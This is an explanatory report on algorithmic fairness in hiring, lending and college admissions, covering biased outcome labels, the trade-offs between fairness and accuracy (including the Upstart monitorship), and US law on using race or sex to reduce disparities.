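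Ratings also depend on who gives them. *A Meta-Analysis of Ratee Race Effects in Performance Ratings* (Kraiger and Ford, 1985) found that white and Black raters each gave higher ratings to workers of their own race, by similar amounts. Unless the two groups of raters judged very different workers, at least one group was biased. However, only 14 studies included Black raters. *The existence and nature of racial bias in supervisory ratings* (Stauffer and Buckley, 2005) re-examined the research and concluded that psychologists were wrong to believe it showed supervisors were not racially biased.

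*The Relation of Job Knowledge, Job Performance, and Supervisory Ratings* pooled 25 studies and found that ratings tracked measured work performance more closely for Black workers than for white workers. This finding cannot rule out an error between groups, because lowering every rating in one group by the same amount would leave the ranking within that group unchanged.

Most of McKay and McDaniel's data came from studies that employers ran to validate tests. Hiring models are usually trained on ratings that affect pay or promotion, and supervisors tend to be more lenient in those ratings. McKay and McDaniel could not test whether this leniency changes the racial gap.

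### Ratings that ignore working conditions

A rating can be wrong even if the rater is not prejudiced. Many schools can check teachers' ratings against their value-added, an estimate of how much each teacher improves students' test scores. *Potential Race and Gender Biases in High-Stakes Teacher Observations* (Grissom and Bartanen, 2021) covers eight years of classroom ratings in Tennessee, in which White teachers scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than Black teachers and women scored 0.30 higher than men. *Exploring Race and Gender Gaps in Classroom Observation Scores in Tennessee* (Grissom, Bartanen and Toone, 2021) reports that the gaps remained between teachers with similar qualifications whose students did equally well. The size of the racial gap depended partly on the observer's race, the racial makeup of the faculty and which students the teacher had.

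In Chicago, Steinberg and Sartain (2020) found that differences between schools explained most of the racial gap in teachers' observation ratings, and that the poverty, earlier achievement and past misconduct of each teacher's students explained the rest. Value-added explained none of it, and teachers did not score lower when the observer was of another race. In effect, the ratings penalised Black teachers for having harder classrooms. Steinberg and Sartain recommend adjusting the scores for classroom and school conditions, which a district could do without using the teacher's race or estimating how many good teachers observers had marked down.

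Which of two ratings a model is trained on can matter as much as the errors in either. In *Potential and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue studied management-track employees at a large retail chain. Women received higher ratings than men for performance but lower ones for "potential". Somers, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, puts the gap in potential ratings at 8.3 percent and reports that women were 14 percent less likely to be promoted. Women later outperformed men with the same potential rating, so the potential ratings underestimated women relative to men. A model trained on potential ratings or promotions would copy this error, which training on performance ratings would avoid.

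Training a model on more years of performance ratings may not reduce bias, because each year's ratings may repeat earlier judgements. *Can gender and race dynamics in performance appraisals be disrupted?* (Bohnet, Hauser and Kristal, 2025) examines a company whose managers normally saw employees' self-ratings. In Harvard Gazette's *Why self-appraisals may not be best way to judge job performance* (2025), Bohnet says that managers generally rated employees lower than employees rated themselves, and that the difference was larger for people of colour. When a disruption kept the self-ratings from managers, the racial gap stayed the same because managers relied on the previous year's ratings.

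### Cashiers working under biased managers

Discrimination can distort even counts of workers' output, because it can change how well people work. Glover, Pallais and Pariente (2017), in *Discrimination as a Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, studied 204 new cashiers in 34 stores of a French grocery chain. About 28 percent had North African or sub-Saharan African names, and the study classified them as minority workers. A computer set all the cashiers' schedules, and they could not request particular shifts, so which manager they worked under on a given day was close to random.

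The researchers measured managers' bias with an implicit association test, which times how quickly people pair North African names with words for bad employees. About two-thirds of managers showed moderate to severe bias. The researchers compared each cashier's performance on days with more and less biased managers. They subtracted the change among majority cashiers so that the effects of managers who were worse at their jobs would not be counted as effects of bias.

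When a manager's bias was one standard deviation higher, minority cashiers' performance changed as follows, relative to that of majority cashiers:

| Measure | Average for all cashiers | Effect on minority cashiers |
|---|---|---|
| Days absent | 1.6% | Up 1 percentage point |
| Time at work | About as scheduled | 3.3 minutes less a day |
| Items scanned per minute | 18.5 | 0.28 fewer |
| Time between customers | 28.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds more |

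Minority and majority cashiers performed about equally overall, but on days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers served an estimated 176 customers, compared with 162 for majority cashiers. An employer checking these records for bias would see no gap between the groups, because biased management hid a minority advantage of about 9 percent. Glover and colleagues think the firm may have hired minority applicants only if they were better than the majority applicants it accepted, because it expected minority workers to do worse in its stores.

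Because the tills recorded the work accurately, this resembles inherited disadvantage rather than label error, except that the employer is causing the disadvantage and could stop it. The most likely mechanism is that biased managers neglected minority cashiers. Minority cashiers did not report that these managers disliked them or gave them worse tasks. Biased managers were less likely to ask minority cashiers to clean, and minority cashiers were slightly less likely to remember those managers afterwards. Cashiers of all backgrounds scanned faster under managers they later remembered.

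The daily comparison is strong evidence that biased managers lowered performance. The 9 percent figure is less certain, because cashiers seldom worked with unbiased managers and the estimate uses only 301 days of work. Managers also took the bias test about 17 months after the work studied, so minority workers' poor performance could have made them biased. Glover and colleagues think this unlikely but could not rule it out.

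### Why default is only partly objective

Whether a borrower can repay a loan depends partly on its terms, even though a default looks more objective than a rating because the borrower either paid or did not. Borrowing $200,000 over 30 years costs about $1,199 a month at 6 percent interest and $1,468 at 8 percent. If a lender charges one group more because it expects more defaults, the higher payments may contribute to those defaults.

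Wealth also affects who defaults. If two borrowers with the same income both lose their jobs for three months, the one with savings can keep paying. Where past discrimination prevented families from building up savings, the lender's records will correctly show more defaults among their children, an inherited disadvantage that relabelling can't remove.

Some label error is still possible because a lender can give one late customer more time without reporting it, but report another to the credit bureaus. Their credit files will differ even though both missed a payment.

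### Thin credit files

Credit records can also hold too little information to show that someone is a good borrower. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) linked credit files for 50 million American consumers to data on mortgages, lenders and demographics. They tested how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted default. They mainly measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter had a worse score than a randomly chosen borrower who paid. By this measure, the score was 7 to 9 percent less accurate for minority and low-income mortgage applicants.

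Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave the disadvantaged groups more weight, and tried machine learning with hundreds of inputs, but the difference in accuracy between groups barely changed. Features of the credit files, such as short histories, few types of account and past defaults, explained about half of the difference. The rest was mainly among people with no recorded default, and Blattner and Nelson attribute it to differences in how defaults reach the files and in how predictable default is.

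Noise hurts good borrowers because a careful lender gives less weight to an unreliable score. Suppose applicants in two groups have an average quality of 50, the lender requires 60, and one applicant in each group scores 70. If 80 percent of the variation in the first group's scores reflects real differences, the lender gives the score a weight of 0.8. It estimates that applicant's quality at 50 + 0.8 × 20, or 66, and approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise in minority applicants' scores has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large. If the second group's scores were that much noisier, the weight would fall to about 0.45 and the estimate to 59, so the lender would refuse that group's applicant.

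In their model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise across groups would close about half the gap in approval rates. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should have accepted anyway. The model doesn't show what these loans would cost, because it leaves out how lenders set interest rates. But it suggests that much of the disparity comes from missing information, which relabelling cannot supply. A person who cannot borrow also builds no credit history, so the next lender sees the same thin file.

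### Machine learning in mortgage lending

Better prediction can widen gaps between groups even when default is the right outcome to predict. Suppose an old model estimates a 5 percent risk of default for each of 100 borrowers, and a better model estimates 2 percent for 50 of them and 8 percent for the other 50. The average risk is still 5 percent, but the safer half can now get cheaper loans and the riskier half will pay more. If a group has more members in the riskier half than in the safer half, it will be worse off on average.

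*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, it widened differences in interest rates between and within groups. But in a VoxEU column, the researchers report that it benefited disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whether to grant a loan. Approvals would probably rise for every group, while average prices could increase for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

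Machine learning can produce these effects by fitting the relationship between permitted inputs and default more closely, or by using those inputs to infer a borrower's race. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the closer fit, so removing proxies would have left much of the disparity in place. They treat recorded defaults as correct, so their analysis cannot measure how much of the difference in risk comes from earlier loan terms or uneven reporting.

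### Guessing how rejected applicants would have done

Lenders can fill in missing outcomes with reject inference, which estimates how refused applicants would have repaid. The simplest version assumes they would have repaid as well as accepted applicants with the same recorded details.

That assumption is reasonable if the details include everything relevant that the loan officer knew. It fails if officers accepted people with low scores only when they had large savings that nobody entered in the data. Those borrowers will repay unusually well, and the model will wrongly predict that other people with low scores are safe to lend to. The method also fails for a district where the lender refused everyone, because there are no repayment records from it.

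Blattner and Nelson estimated the default risk of refused mortgage applicants from how they repaid other debts, such as car loans. Among people who got mortgages, default on other loans closely tracked default on the mortgage. This method improves on pure extrapolation, but it cannot cover people whom every lender refused. Someone who can afford a car loan may also still struggle with a mortgage.

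They also used a natural experiment created by the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, under which regulators examine whether banks serve the credit needs of their local communities. Banks lend more freely just before an examination. Suppose a bank usually approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 30 of those 600 default. Before an examination it approves 650 of 1,000 similar applicants, and 36 default. The extra 50 borrowers account for six defaults, a rate of 12 percent, compared with 5 percent for the other 600.

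This shows the risk only of applicants just below the usual cut-off, and only if the examination did not change who applied. To estimate the risk of the other 350, Blattner and Nelson had to assume that default risk follows a bell curve within each group. The further an applicant is from the cut-off, the more the estimate depends on that assumption.

A lender can replace the assumption with evidence by approving a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose it lends to 200 of them, losing $5,000 on each default and earning $1,000 on each repaid loan. If 30 default, the lender makes $20,000 and learns that the default rate is 15 percent, give or take 5 points. If 60 default, it loses $160,000. The lender can limit this risk by choosing how many loans to make.

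### Test scores and grades in admissions

Colleges usually judge an admissions test by whether it predicts first-year grades. On this measure, such tests overestimate Black and Hispanic students, though many people expect the reverse. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019), a study by the College Board, which owns the test, examined 223,858 students at 171 colleges. The figures below show how far each group's grades differed from the prediction, in points on a four-point scale. A minus sign means students did worse than predicted.

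| Group | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from high-school grades | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Asian | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Parents without a high-school diploma | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

The errors are small compared with the differences between individual students, and the combined prediction is about as far off for men as for Black students. Marini and colleagues also found that the SAT predicted better relative to high-school grades at more selective colleges, while grades predicted better than the SAT at less selective ones. One reason may be that nearly everyone at a very selective college had excellent high-school grades.

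An imperfect measure would produce some overprediction. A test score reflects both preparation and luck. If students from weaker schools are less prepared on average, their high scorers are more likely to have been lucky, and their later grades will tend to fall short of the prediction. Combining the SAT with high-school grades reduces the overprediction for Black students from 0.18 points to 0.10, which suggests that missing information causes part of it.

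High schools may account for some of the rest, which would make that part an inherited disadvantage. Mbekeani and Koretz, in *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools*, followed students who left New York City's public high schools in 2011. They argue that scores may appear to overpredict Black and Hispanic students' college performance partly because these students attended schools whose graduates of every race do worse in college than their scores predict.

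High-school grades could also contain label error. Duke Sanford School of Public Policy describes research on teachers whose first classrooms had white students well ahead of Black students. These teachers later showed larger racial gaps in their evaluations of students, and the first classroom accounted for more than half of the later gap. But Black students do worse in college than their high-school grades predict, when they should do better if such judgements had unfairly lowered those grades. Any such bias is therefore either small or outweighed by something else.

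The national averages also hide differences between colleges. *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce, covers about 475,000 students at 176 colleges. According to Higher Ed Dive, predictions from the SAT's mathematics section differed between men and women at 16 percent of colleges and between Latino and white students at 19 percent. A college therefore can't assume the national result applies to its own students.

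### Whether college grades are the right outcome

A B in physics may take more ability than an A in an easier course, but the case for overprediction depends on grades being a correct measure of how students did. *Effects of range restriction and criterion contamination on differential validity* adjusted for course choice in data on 363,004 students, and SAT scores then correlated more strongly with performance. After a further correction for the narrower range of scores among admitted students, the correlation did not differ significantly among Black, Hispanic and white students. Even with equal correlations, a test can rank students well within each group and still predict grades that are too high for one group.

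College conditions may also lower students' grades, just as managers lowered the cashiers' performance. If students do worse because they work long hours to pay their fees, or because instructors give them less attention, the college is partly responsible for the overprediction. The cashiers worked under different managers on different days, so researchers could separate the manager's effect from the worker's ability. Few colleges assign students to instructors in a way that allows this comparison.

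First-year grades leave out much of what colleges care about, including whether students graduate. Later grades exist only for students who stay enrolled. In a College Board study that followed students for four years, the sample shrank by a quarter, from 111,899 to 83,795. Past admission decisions are available for every applicant, but a model trained on them copies the preferences behind them, as happened at St George's.

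### Where better labels would help

| Field | Common label | Main distortion | What relabelling could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Supervisor's rating | Label error of disputed size, and biased management that lowers performance | A good deal where a better measure of the work exists |
| Credit | Default | Inherited disadvantage, thin files and missing outcomes | Little, apart from correcting uneven reporting |
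| Admissions | First-year grades or past decisions | Inherited disadvantage and missing outcomes; label error in past decisions | Much if it replaces past decisions, less if it adjusts grades |

The case for correcting the label is therefore strongest in hiring, though the evidence does not support assuming that the whole racial gap in ratings is error. The case is weakest in credit, where lenders instead need more information about people with short credit histories and repayment data on some of the applicants they now refuse. In admissions, past decisions are clearly a label to replace if a college trains its model on them. A college whose model already predicts grades will probably find that most of the remaining gap comes from conditions before college or on campus.

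Re-rating work without knowing who did it could expose supervisors' errors, and would also reveal label error in college marks. Lenders can check whether they gave customers who missed the same payments the same extra time and reported them to the credit bureaus in the same way. Employers who compare ratings with output should also check whether workers' output changes under a different manager. A chain that schedules shifts by computer may already have the records for that test, but it also needs to know each worker's race or sex.

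## What a smaller disparity costs in accuracy

Better labels will not close every gap between groups, and a firm that wants to narrow the remaining gaps may have to accept less accurate predictions. Defenders of accurate prediction expect the loss of accuracy to be substantial, while supporters of a duty to search expect it to be close to zero. Researchers have measured the loss in lending, hiring, health care and public services. In some cases both accuracy and fairness improved, and in one a large reduction in disparity would have cost investors about an eighth of their expected profit.

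### Searching for the fairest lending model

Most searches train many models and keep the best one, so they can miss a fairer model they never trained. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) uses integer programming, an optimisation method that can prove no better answer exists. It searches only linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off. The program finds the linear model that minimises the gap between groups without refusing more good borrowers or approving more defaulters than the lender's model does. These limits are stricter than requiring equal accuracy.

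They used three public datasets: 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German borrowers, and 32,561 people whose income a model predicted. They measured disparity as the difference between groups in the share of good borrowers refused. In the FICO data, the groups were people with little credit history and everyone else, and in the other two datasets they were men and women. The lender's model was either a logistic regression or a random forest, and they tested each under normal conditions, tighter lending and a lower repayment rate.

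That made 18 audits, and the search found a model with a smaller gap in all of them, although the limits on errors were half a percentage point looser when the lender used a random forest. These are the results for the FICO data with a logistic regression under normal conditions:

| | Lender's model, search data | Fairer model, search data | Lender's model, new data | Fairer model, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
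| Gap between groups | 13.9 points | 3.3 points | 10.2 points | 2.3 points |
| Good borrowers refused | 52.3% | 50.9% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| Defaulters approved | 9.6% | 8.6% | 11.6% | 12.6% |

On the data used for the search, the fairer model was better in every respect. On new data it kept most of its fairness advantage but made slightly more errors of both kinds. The gap shrank on new data in 15 of the 18 audits, but errors sometimes rose sharply. Under tighter lending, the share of FICO defaulters approved rose from 3.9 to 8.2 percent. In the German data under normal conditions, it rose from 34 to 62 percent. The German search used only 200 records, so it probably overfitted them.

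### What one percentage point costs a lender

In the table's new-data results, each error rate rose by only about one percentage point. To put that in money, suppose 1,000 people apply for loans, 800 of them would repay, and each repaid loan earns $1,000. Gillis and colleagues use a rule of thumb that a lender needs three good loans to make up for one default, so each default costs $3,000.

| | Lender's model | Fairer model |
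|---|---|---|
| Good loans made | 390 | 383 |
| Defaults | 23 | 25 |
| Profit | $321,000 | $308,000 |

The lender makes seven fewer good loans, has two more defaults and loses about 4 percent of its profit. If only 500 of the 1,000 applicants would repay, the lender would earn $70,000 with one model and $50,500 with the other, a loss of 28 percent. A one-point loss in accuracy can therefore be minor for a lender with mostly reliable applicants and serious for one with a thin profit margin.

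The true loss in accuracy could be zero or twice as large. The new data contained only about 2,100 records, so chance alone could move either error rate by a percentage point or two.

### Public programmes with few places

The best-known evidence that fairness can be almost free comes from programmes that give help to a small number of people. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four of these problems:

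- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
- San Jose, California, had to choose which apartment buildings to inspect first.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one state who were most likely to drop out.
- DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for teachers, supplied public data for a hypothetical plan to help 1,000 projects at risk of missing their funding goals.

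The baseline in each case was the model with the highest precision, the share of people or projects on its list that turned out to need help. The researchers gave each group its own cut-off, so that the list stayed the same length but reached the same share of those in need in every group. In Johnson County, the original models had reached at-risk white people at a rate 40 to 100 percent higher than at-risk Black people. The new cut-offs brought the two rates close to equal. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four settings, which would be five people on Johnson County's list of 500.

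The loss was probably small because the programmes had few places and many strong candidates just below the cut-off. If a county replaces 40 people who have a 51 percent chance of returning to jail with 40 who have a 49 percent chance, it can expect to lose less than one correct choice. Rodolfa and colleagues expected larger losses where a programme has places for more people, or where the data predict outcomes much less accurately for one group. The second condition holds in mortgage lending, where Blattner and Nelson found credit scores less accurate for minority applicants.

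In the first Johnson County test, every model had a large disparity before the researchers changed the cut-offs, so a developer could not have solved the problem just by choosing a different one of those models. Separate cut-offs for each group did solve it, but employers may not set different cut-offs by race or sex on employment tests.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) also used race in an older simulation of college admissions. They took a national survey that followed American eighth-graders from 1988 into college, and compared predictions of college grades made with and without race. For any given share of Black students in the admitted class, the predictions that used race produced a class with better grades. The result is now mainly of historical interest to American colleges, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

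### Interviewing applicants the firm knows little about

An employer can also increase diversity without using race, by interviewing more applicants whose prospects are uncertain. Li, Raymond and Bergman tested this in *Hiring as Exploration*, using applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. A standard model recommends the applicants with the highest predicted chance of success, who tend to resemble past hires. Their model added a bonus for uncertainty. If one applicant's predicted chance is 20 percent, give or take 2 points, and another's is 17 percent, give or take 8, the model scores them 22 and 25, selects the second for an interview, and learns from the result.

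According to MIT Sloan, bonuses tended to be larger for people with unusual degrees, work histories or home regions, and nobody programmed the model to favour women or minorities. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 10 percent of the people the company's recruiters selected and 23 percent of those the new model selected. Their share fell to about 2 percent with standard models, or 5 percent with standard models that kept learning from new results. About a quarter of the new model's choices would have received and accepted an offer, compared with 10 percent of the recruiters' choices.

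The company could therefore have improved on its recruiters in both respects. A firm that already uses a good model might still have to give up some accuracy to increase diversity. The outcome label is the company's own decision to make an offer, so the label would reflect any bias among its interviewers. The results for applicants the company never interviewed are estimates.

Exploration makes a firm's choices worse at first, because the firm interviews some people who are less likely to succeed. A company that interviews thousands of people can make up for this through better predictions later, but one that hires twice a year probably can't.

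### A test of whether a fairer model would cost anything

A court or regulator needs a way to check a firm's claim that its disparity is necessary. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents a statistical test for this. An analyst trains an alternative model on half the data, then uses the other half to check whether the alternative is fairer than the firm's model and at least as accurate for each group. The analyst repeats this with several random splits and uses the median result.

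The repetition guards against cherry-picking. An analyst could run a single-split test ten times and report only the best result. If the test has a 5 percent error rate and the runs are independent, the analyst would have about a 40 percent chance of reporting an improvement that doesn't exist. The median result is much less likely to show a false improvement by chance.

They applied the test to the health-care software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, using records of 48,784 patients. They measured accuracy by how many chronic conditions the patients enrolled for extra care had the following year, and unfairness by the difference between Black and white patients. Their alternative was a random forest that predicted illness. The figures are averages over seven splits:

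| Chronic conditions per enrolled patient | Hospital's software | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| White patients | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Difference | 1.4 | 0.25 |

The alternative found sicker patients in both groups and nearly removed the difference between them. The test supported a reduction in disparity of at least 64 percent with no loss of accuracy for either group.

Auerbach and colleagues then repeated the analysis with accuracy defined as finding the patients with the highest costs, which is what the hospital's software predicted. They could not show that a fairer model was possible without losing accuracy by this measure. An analyst who trusted the cost label would have concluded that reducing the disparity might require a less accurate model, although the hospital could have both found sicker patients and treated the groups more equally. The postcode in the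 worked example also makes an avoidable disparity look necessary for accuracy.

A failed test also does not prove that a disparity is necessary, because the analyst may have had too little data or a poor method of finding alternatives.

### The Upstart agreement

The most detailed public record of a company facing this trade-off concerns Upstart, an online platform that uses a machine-learning model to assess applicants for loans funded by banks and investors. The model uses education as well as credit history. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended a historically Black or Hispanic-serving college. Upstart disputed this.

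According to the law firm Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), Upstart then stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one racial minority predominated had the same average as other colleges. In December 2020 it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let Relman Colfax monitor its model. The firm's technical team included BLDS, which is now one of the plaintiffs challenging the new Regulation B.

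Under the agreement, which the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2020) published, the monitor was to look for less discriminatory practices that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". Much of the later dispute was about how closely an alternative had to match the original model's predictiveness.

The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race or sex. But Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90 percent of white applicants', so the monitor's rules required a search for alternatives. Upstart later adopted the 90 percent threshold, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule.

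### The two alternative models

The monitor searched by removing different combinations of inputs and adjusting the model's settings. It judged accuracy by Upstart's own error score, which covers both default and early repayment and whose scale is confidential. Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focused on two alternatives:

| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
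| Black applicants' relative approval rate | Higher | Higher, reaching at least 90% |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

If the banks and investors expected $10 million in profit from a set of loans, they would expect $9.64 million with Model 2 and $8.78 million with Model 4. Upstart would earn more at first, because it collects a fee on each loan, but it could lose business if its partners' returns fell.

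These profit estimates assume that Upstart's existing model predicts every loan correctly, which the monitor knew to be false. When it checked loans from 2017 and early 2018, all three models had predicted too many defaults. If the people Upstart refused were also less likely to default than predicted, lending to more of them would cost less than estimated in the table. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the existing model did, so its worse error score probably came from its predictions of early repayment.

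The monitor also checked whether the loss of accuracy would last. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same period, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better in two of five subsamples. This suggests that some of the original model's advantage came from patterns that soon stopped holding. However, the monitor chose which inputs to remove using data from as late as 2021, which may have helped the alternative.

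### The disagreement over acceptable loss

Relman Colfax, the monitor, proposed that Upstart accept a fairer model if its error score fell within the existing model's likely range. It estimated that range as 10 points either side of the average, which would include the existing model's result about 68 percent of the time. Model 2 was inside the range, but Model 4 was not. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore asked Upstart to apply the same rule to future models, and Upstart refused.

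Upstart preferred to compare two models directly on the same samples of loans and to reject the alternative if it was reliably worse. It argued that it depends more on precise predictions than a traditional bank does, because the investors who supply its money are very sensitive to errors in predicted risk.

Upstart had the better statistical argument. Suppose the existing model's error scores on five samples are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's error is 5 points higher on each. The two ranges overlap almost completely because the variation comes from the samples and affects both models equally, but the alternative is worse on every sample.

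The monitor's stronger point was that a difference can be real and still too small to matter. It warned that a lender who demands equal performance will rarely adopt a fairer model, because developers have already tuned the existing one for performance. Testing would then become "window-dressing". But the monitor's range is a poor measure of what matters to a business, because more testing narrows it. With 15 samples instead of five, it would shrink from about 10 points to 5, but a 7-point loss would cost investors the same amount either way.

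A limit based on money would have addressed both sides' concerns better. Upstart already had a rough one, because it usually did not replace a model unless the new one improved the error score by at least 1 point. If a gain of less than a point did not justify an update, Upstart could hardly have called a loss of the same size unacceptable. A 1-point limit would still have excluded Model 2, so the parties would have had to argue openly about whether the improvement for Black applicants was worth 3.6 percent of expected profit.

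The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement on this point, though Upstart had adopted nearly all the other recommendations. Upstart proposed its own method, adversarial debiasing, in which a second model detects disparities and the first learns to reduce them. Nat Hoopes, Upstart's head of government affairs, said in the Student Borrower Protection Center's *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI* (2024) that the company's measures "achieve the same fairness objectives", but the monitor did not verify this. Upstart also proposed a special programme of cheaper loans for disadvantaged applicants, but the civil-rights groups and the monitor declined to endorse it.

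### How much loss lenders and regulators have accepted

No court has decided how much accuracy a lender must give up, but regulators have sometimes expected lenders to bear a cost. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) describes cases in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau objected to the discretion that Honda's and Toyota's finance companies gave car dealers to raise interest rates. In each case, the Bureau identified three alternative policies, all of which would have reduced the lender's interest income. These cases are weak evidence of what the Bureau would demand now that it has amended Regulation B.

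Some lenders set their own limits on how much accuracy they will give up. The monitor knew of institutions that would reject an alternative only if a standard measure of accuracy fell by 5 percent. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) reports interviews with people who work on fair-lending programmes. A few described building thousands of models and choosing the fairest one within 1 or 2 percent of the best performance. Others complained that regulators had never said how to test for disparities. These limits are easy to apply, but as the FICO example shows, the same small loss of accuracy can reduce one lender's profit by 4 percent and another's by 28 percent.

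Retraining one type of model soon stops reducing the disparity. In several tests by Hays and colleagues, this happened after fewer than ten models. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing different types of model as well as different versions of one type, and uses mortgage lending as its case study. A lender whose retrained models all have a similar disparity may still find a fairer one by trying another type of model or changing the inputs.

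### When the cost is near zero

Reducing a disparity lowers accuracy least where the current method is poor. The Fortune 500 company's recruiting and the hospital's software could both have been made more accurate and fairer at the same time. An organisation also loses little accuracy when it chooses a few people from many similar candidates, as in Johnson County, provided it is allowed to use separate cut-offs. A lender with an ordinary model can often reduce the disparity modestly with very little loss of accuracy, because many models perform about equally well.

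A large reduction in a good model's disparity is more expensive. Model 4 helped Black applicants much more than Model 2 did but would have cost investors more than three times as much. The cost also rises when the groups' true repayment or success rates differ and the firm wants equal selection rates, when the data are less informative about one group, or when one default wipes out the profit on many loans.

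A firm that says a fairer model is too expensive should be able to state how much money it would lose, measured on people whose records were not used to build either model, and an advocate who says the fairer model costs nothing should have to support that claim in the same way. Neither figure means much until both sides agree that the model is predicting an appropriate outcome.

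## Whether a developer may consider race or sex to reduce a disparity

Adopting a fairer model could lead to a lawsuit even if it would cost a firm almost nothing. Someone has to examine applicants' race or sex to know that the model is fairer, and a rejected applicant can argue that the firm chose the model because of those traits. Such a choice would be disparate treatment, which business necessity does not excuse. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of majority groups can bring disparate treatment claims on the same terms as anyone else.

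The legal risk rises the more directly the developer uses the trait:

| Remedy | What the developer does with race or sex | Position in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring a disparity | Compares the groups' selection rates | Lawful |
| Choosing among neutral models | Compares the models' effects on each group and picks one | Probably lawful before the model scores anyone, but disputed |
| Using the trait in training | Lets it influence the model's weights, then removes it | Unsettled |
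| Correcting labels by group | Changes one group's recorded outcomes before training | Unsettled and riskier |
| Separate cut-offs | Requires different scores from different groups | Banned for employment tests |

Private firms must comply with statutes such as Title VII. Public employers, state universities and school districts must also comply with the Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution. When a government bases a decision on race, courts apply strict scrutiny, a test that few policies pass. The government must show that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

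### Measuring a disparity

Counting selections by race or sex does not change anyone's chances, and no one can enforce a disparate-impact law without these counts. Knowing about a disparity is also different from intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, although legislators knew that veterans were overwhelmingly men. The Court required a plaintiff to show that the state acted "because of" the harm to women, not merely "in spite of" it.

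The argument against measuring a disparity is mostly practical. Once a firm has measured one, one group can sue it for keeping the model and another for replacing it, so a cautious lawyer may advise against measuring it. Measuring is also harder for lenders, because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about an applicant's race outside mortgage lending.

### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) is the leading Supreme Court case on what an employer may do after finding a disparity. New Haven, Connecticut, paid a consulting firm $100,000 to develop exams for promoting firefighters to lieutenant and captain. The consultants interviewed officers, rode along with them and drew the written questions from sources the fire department had approved. The written exam counted for 60 percent of the score and an oral exam for 40 percent, as the city's contract with the union required.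 In late 2003, 118 firefighters took the exams.

| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the lieutenant exam | 43 | 19 | 15 |
| Passed | 25 (58%) | 6 (32%) | 3 (20%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Took the captain exam | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| Passed | 16 (64%) | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |
| Eligible for immediate promotion | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it did not. The civil service board split two to two, so the results never took effect. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had passed then sued. Frank Ricci, one of the plaintiffs, has dyslexia and had spent more than $1,000 buying study materials and paying a neighbour to record them on tape.

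The Court ruled for the firefighters by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white, which was disparate treatment however good its motives. The need to avoid disparate-impact liability could excuse this only if the employer had "a strong basis in evidence" for believing it would be liable if it did not take the race-based action. Kennedy rejected a stricter rule, that employers could act only if they had actually broken the law, because it would nearly halt voluntary compliance. He also rejected the city's view that a good-faith fear of liability was enough, because employers would then discard lawful tests at the first sign of a racial gap, which would amount to a quota system.

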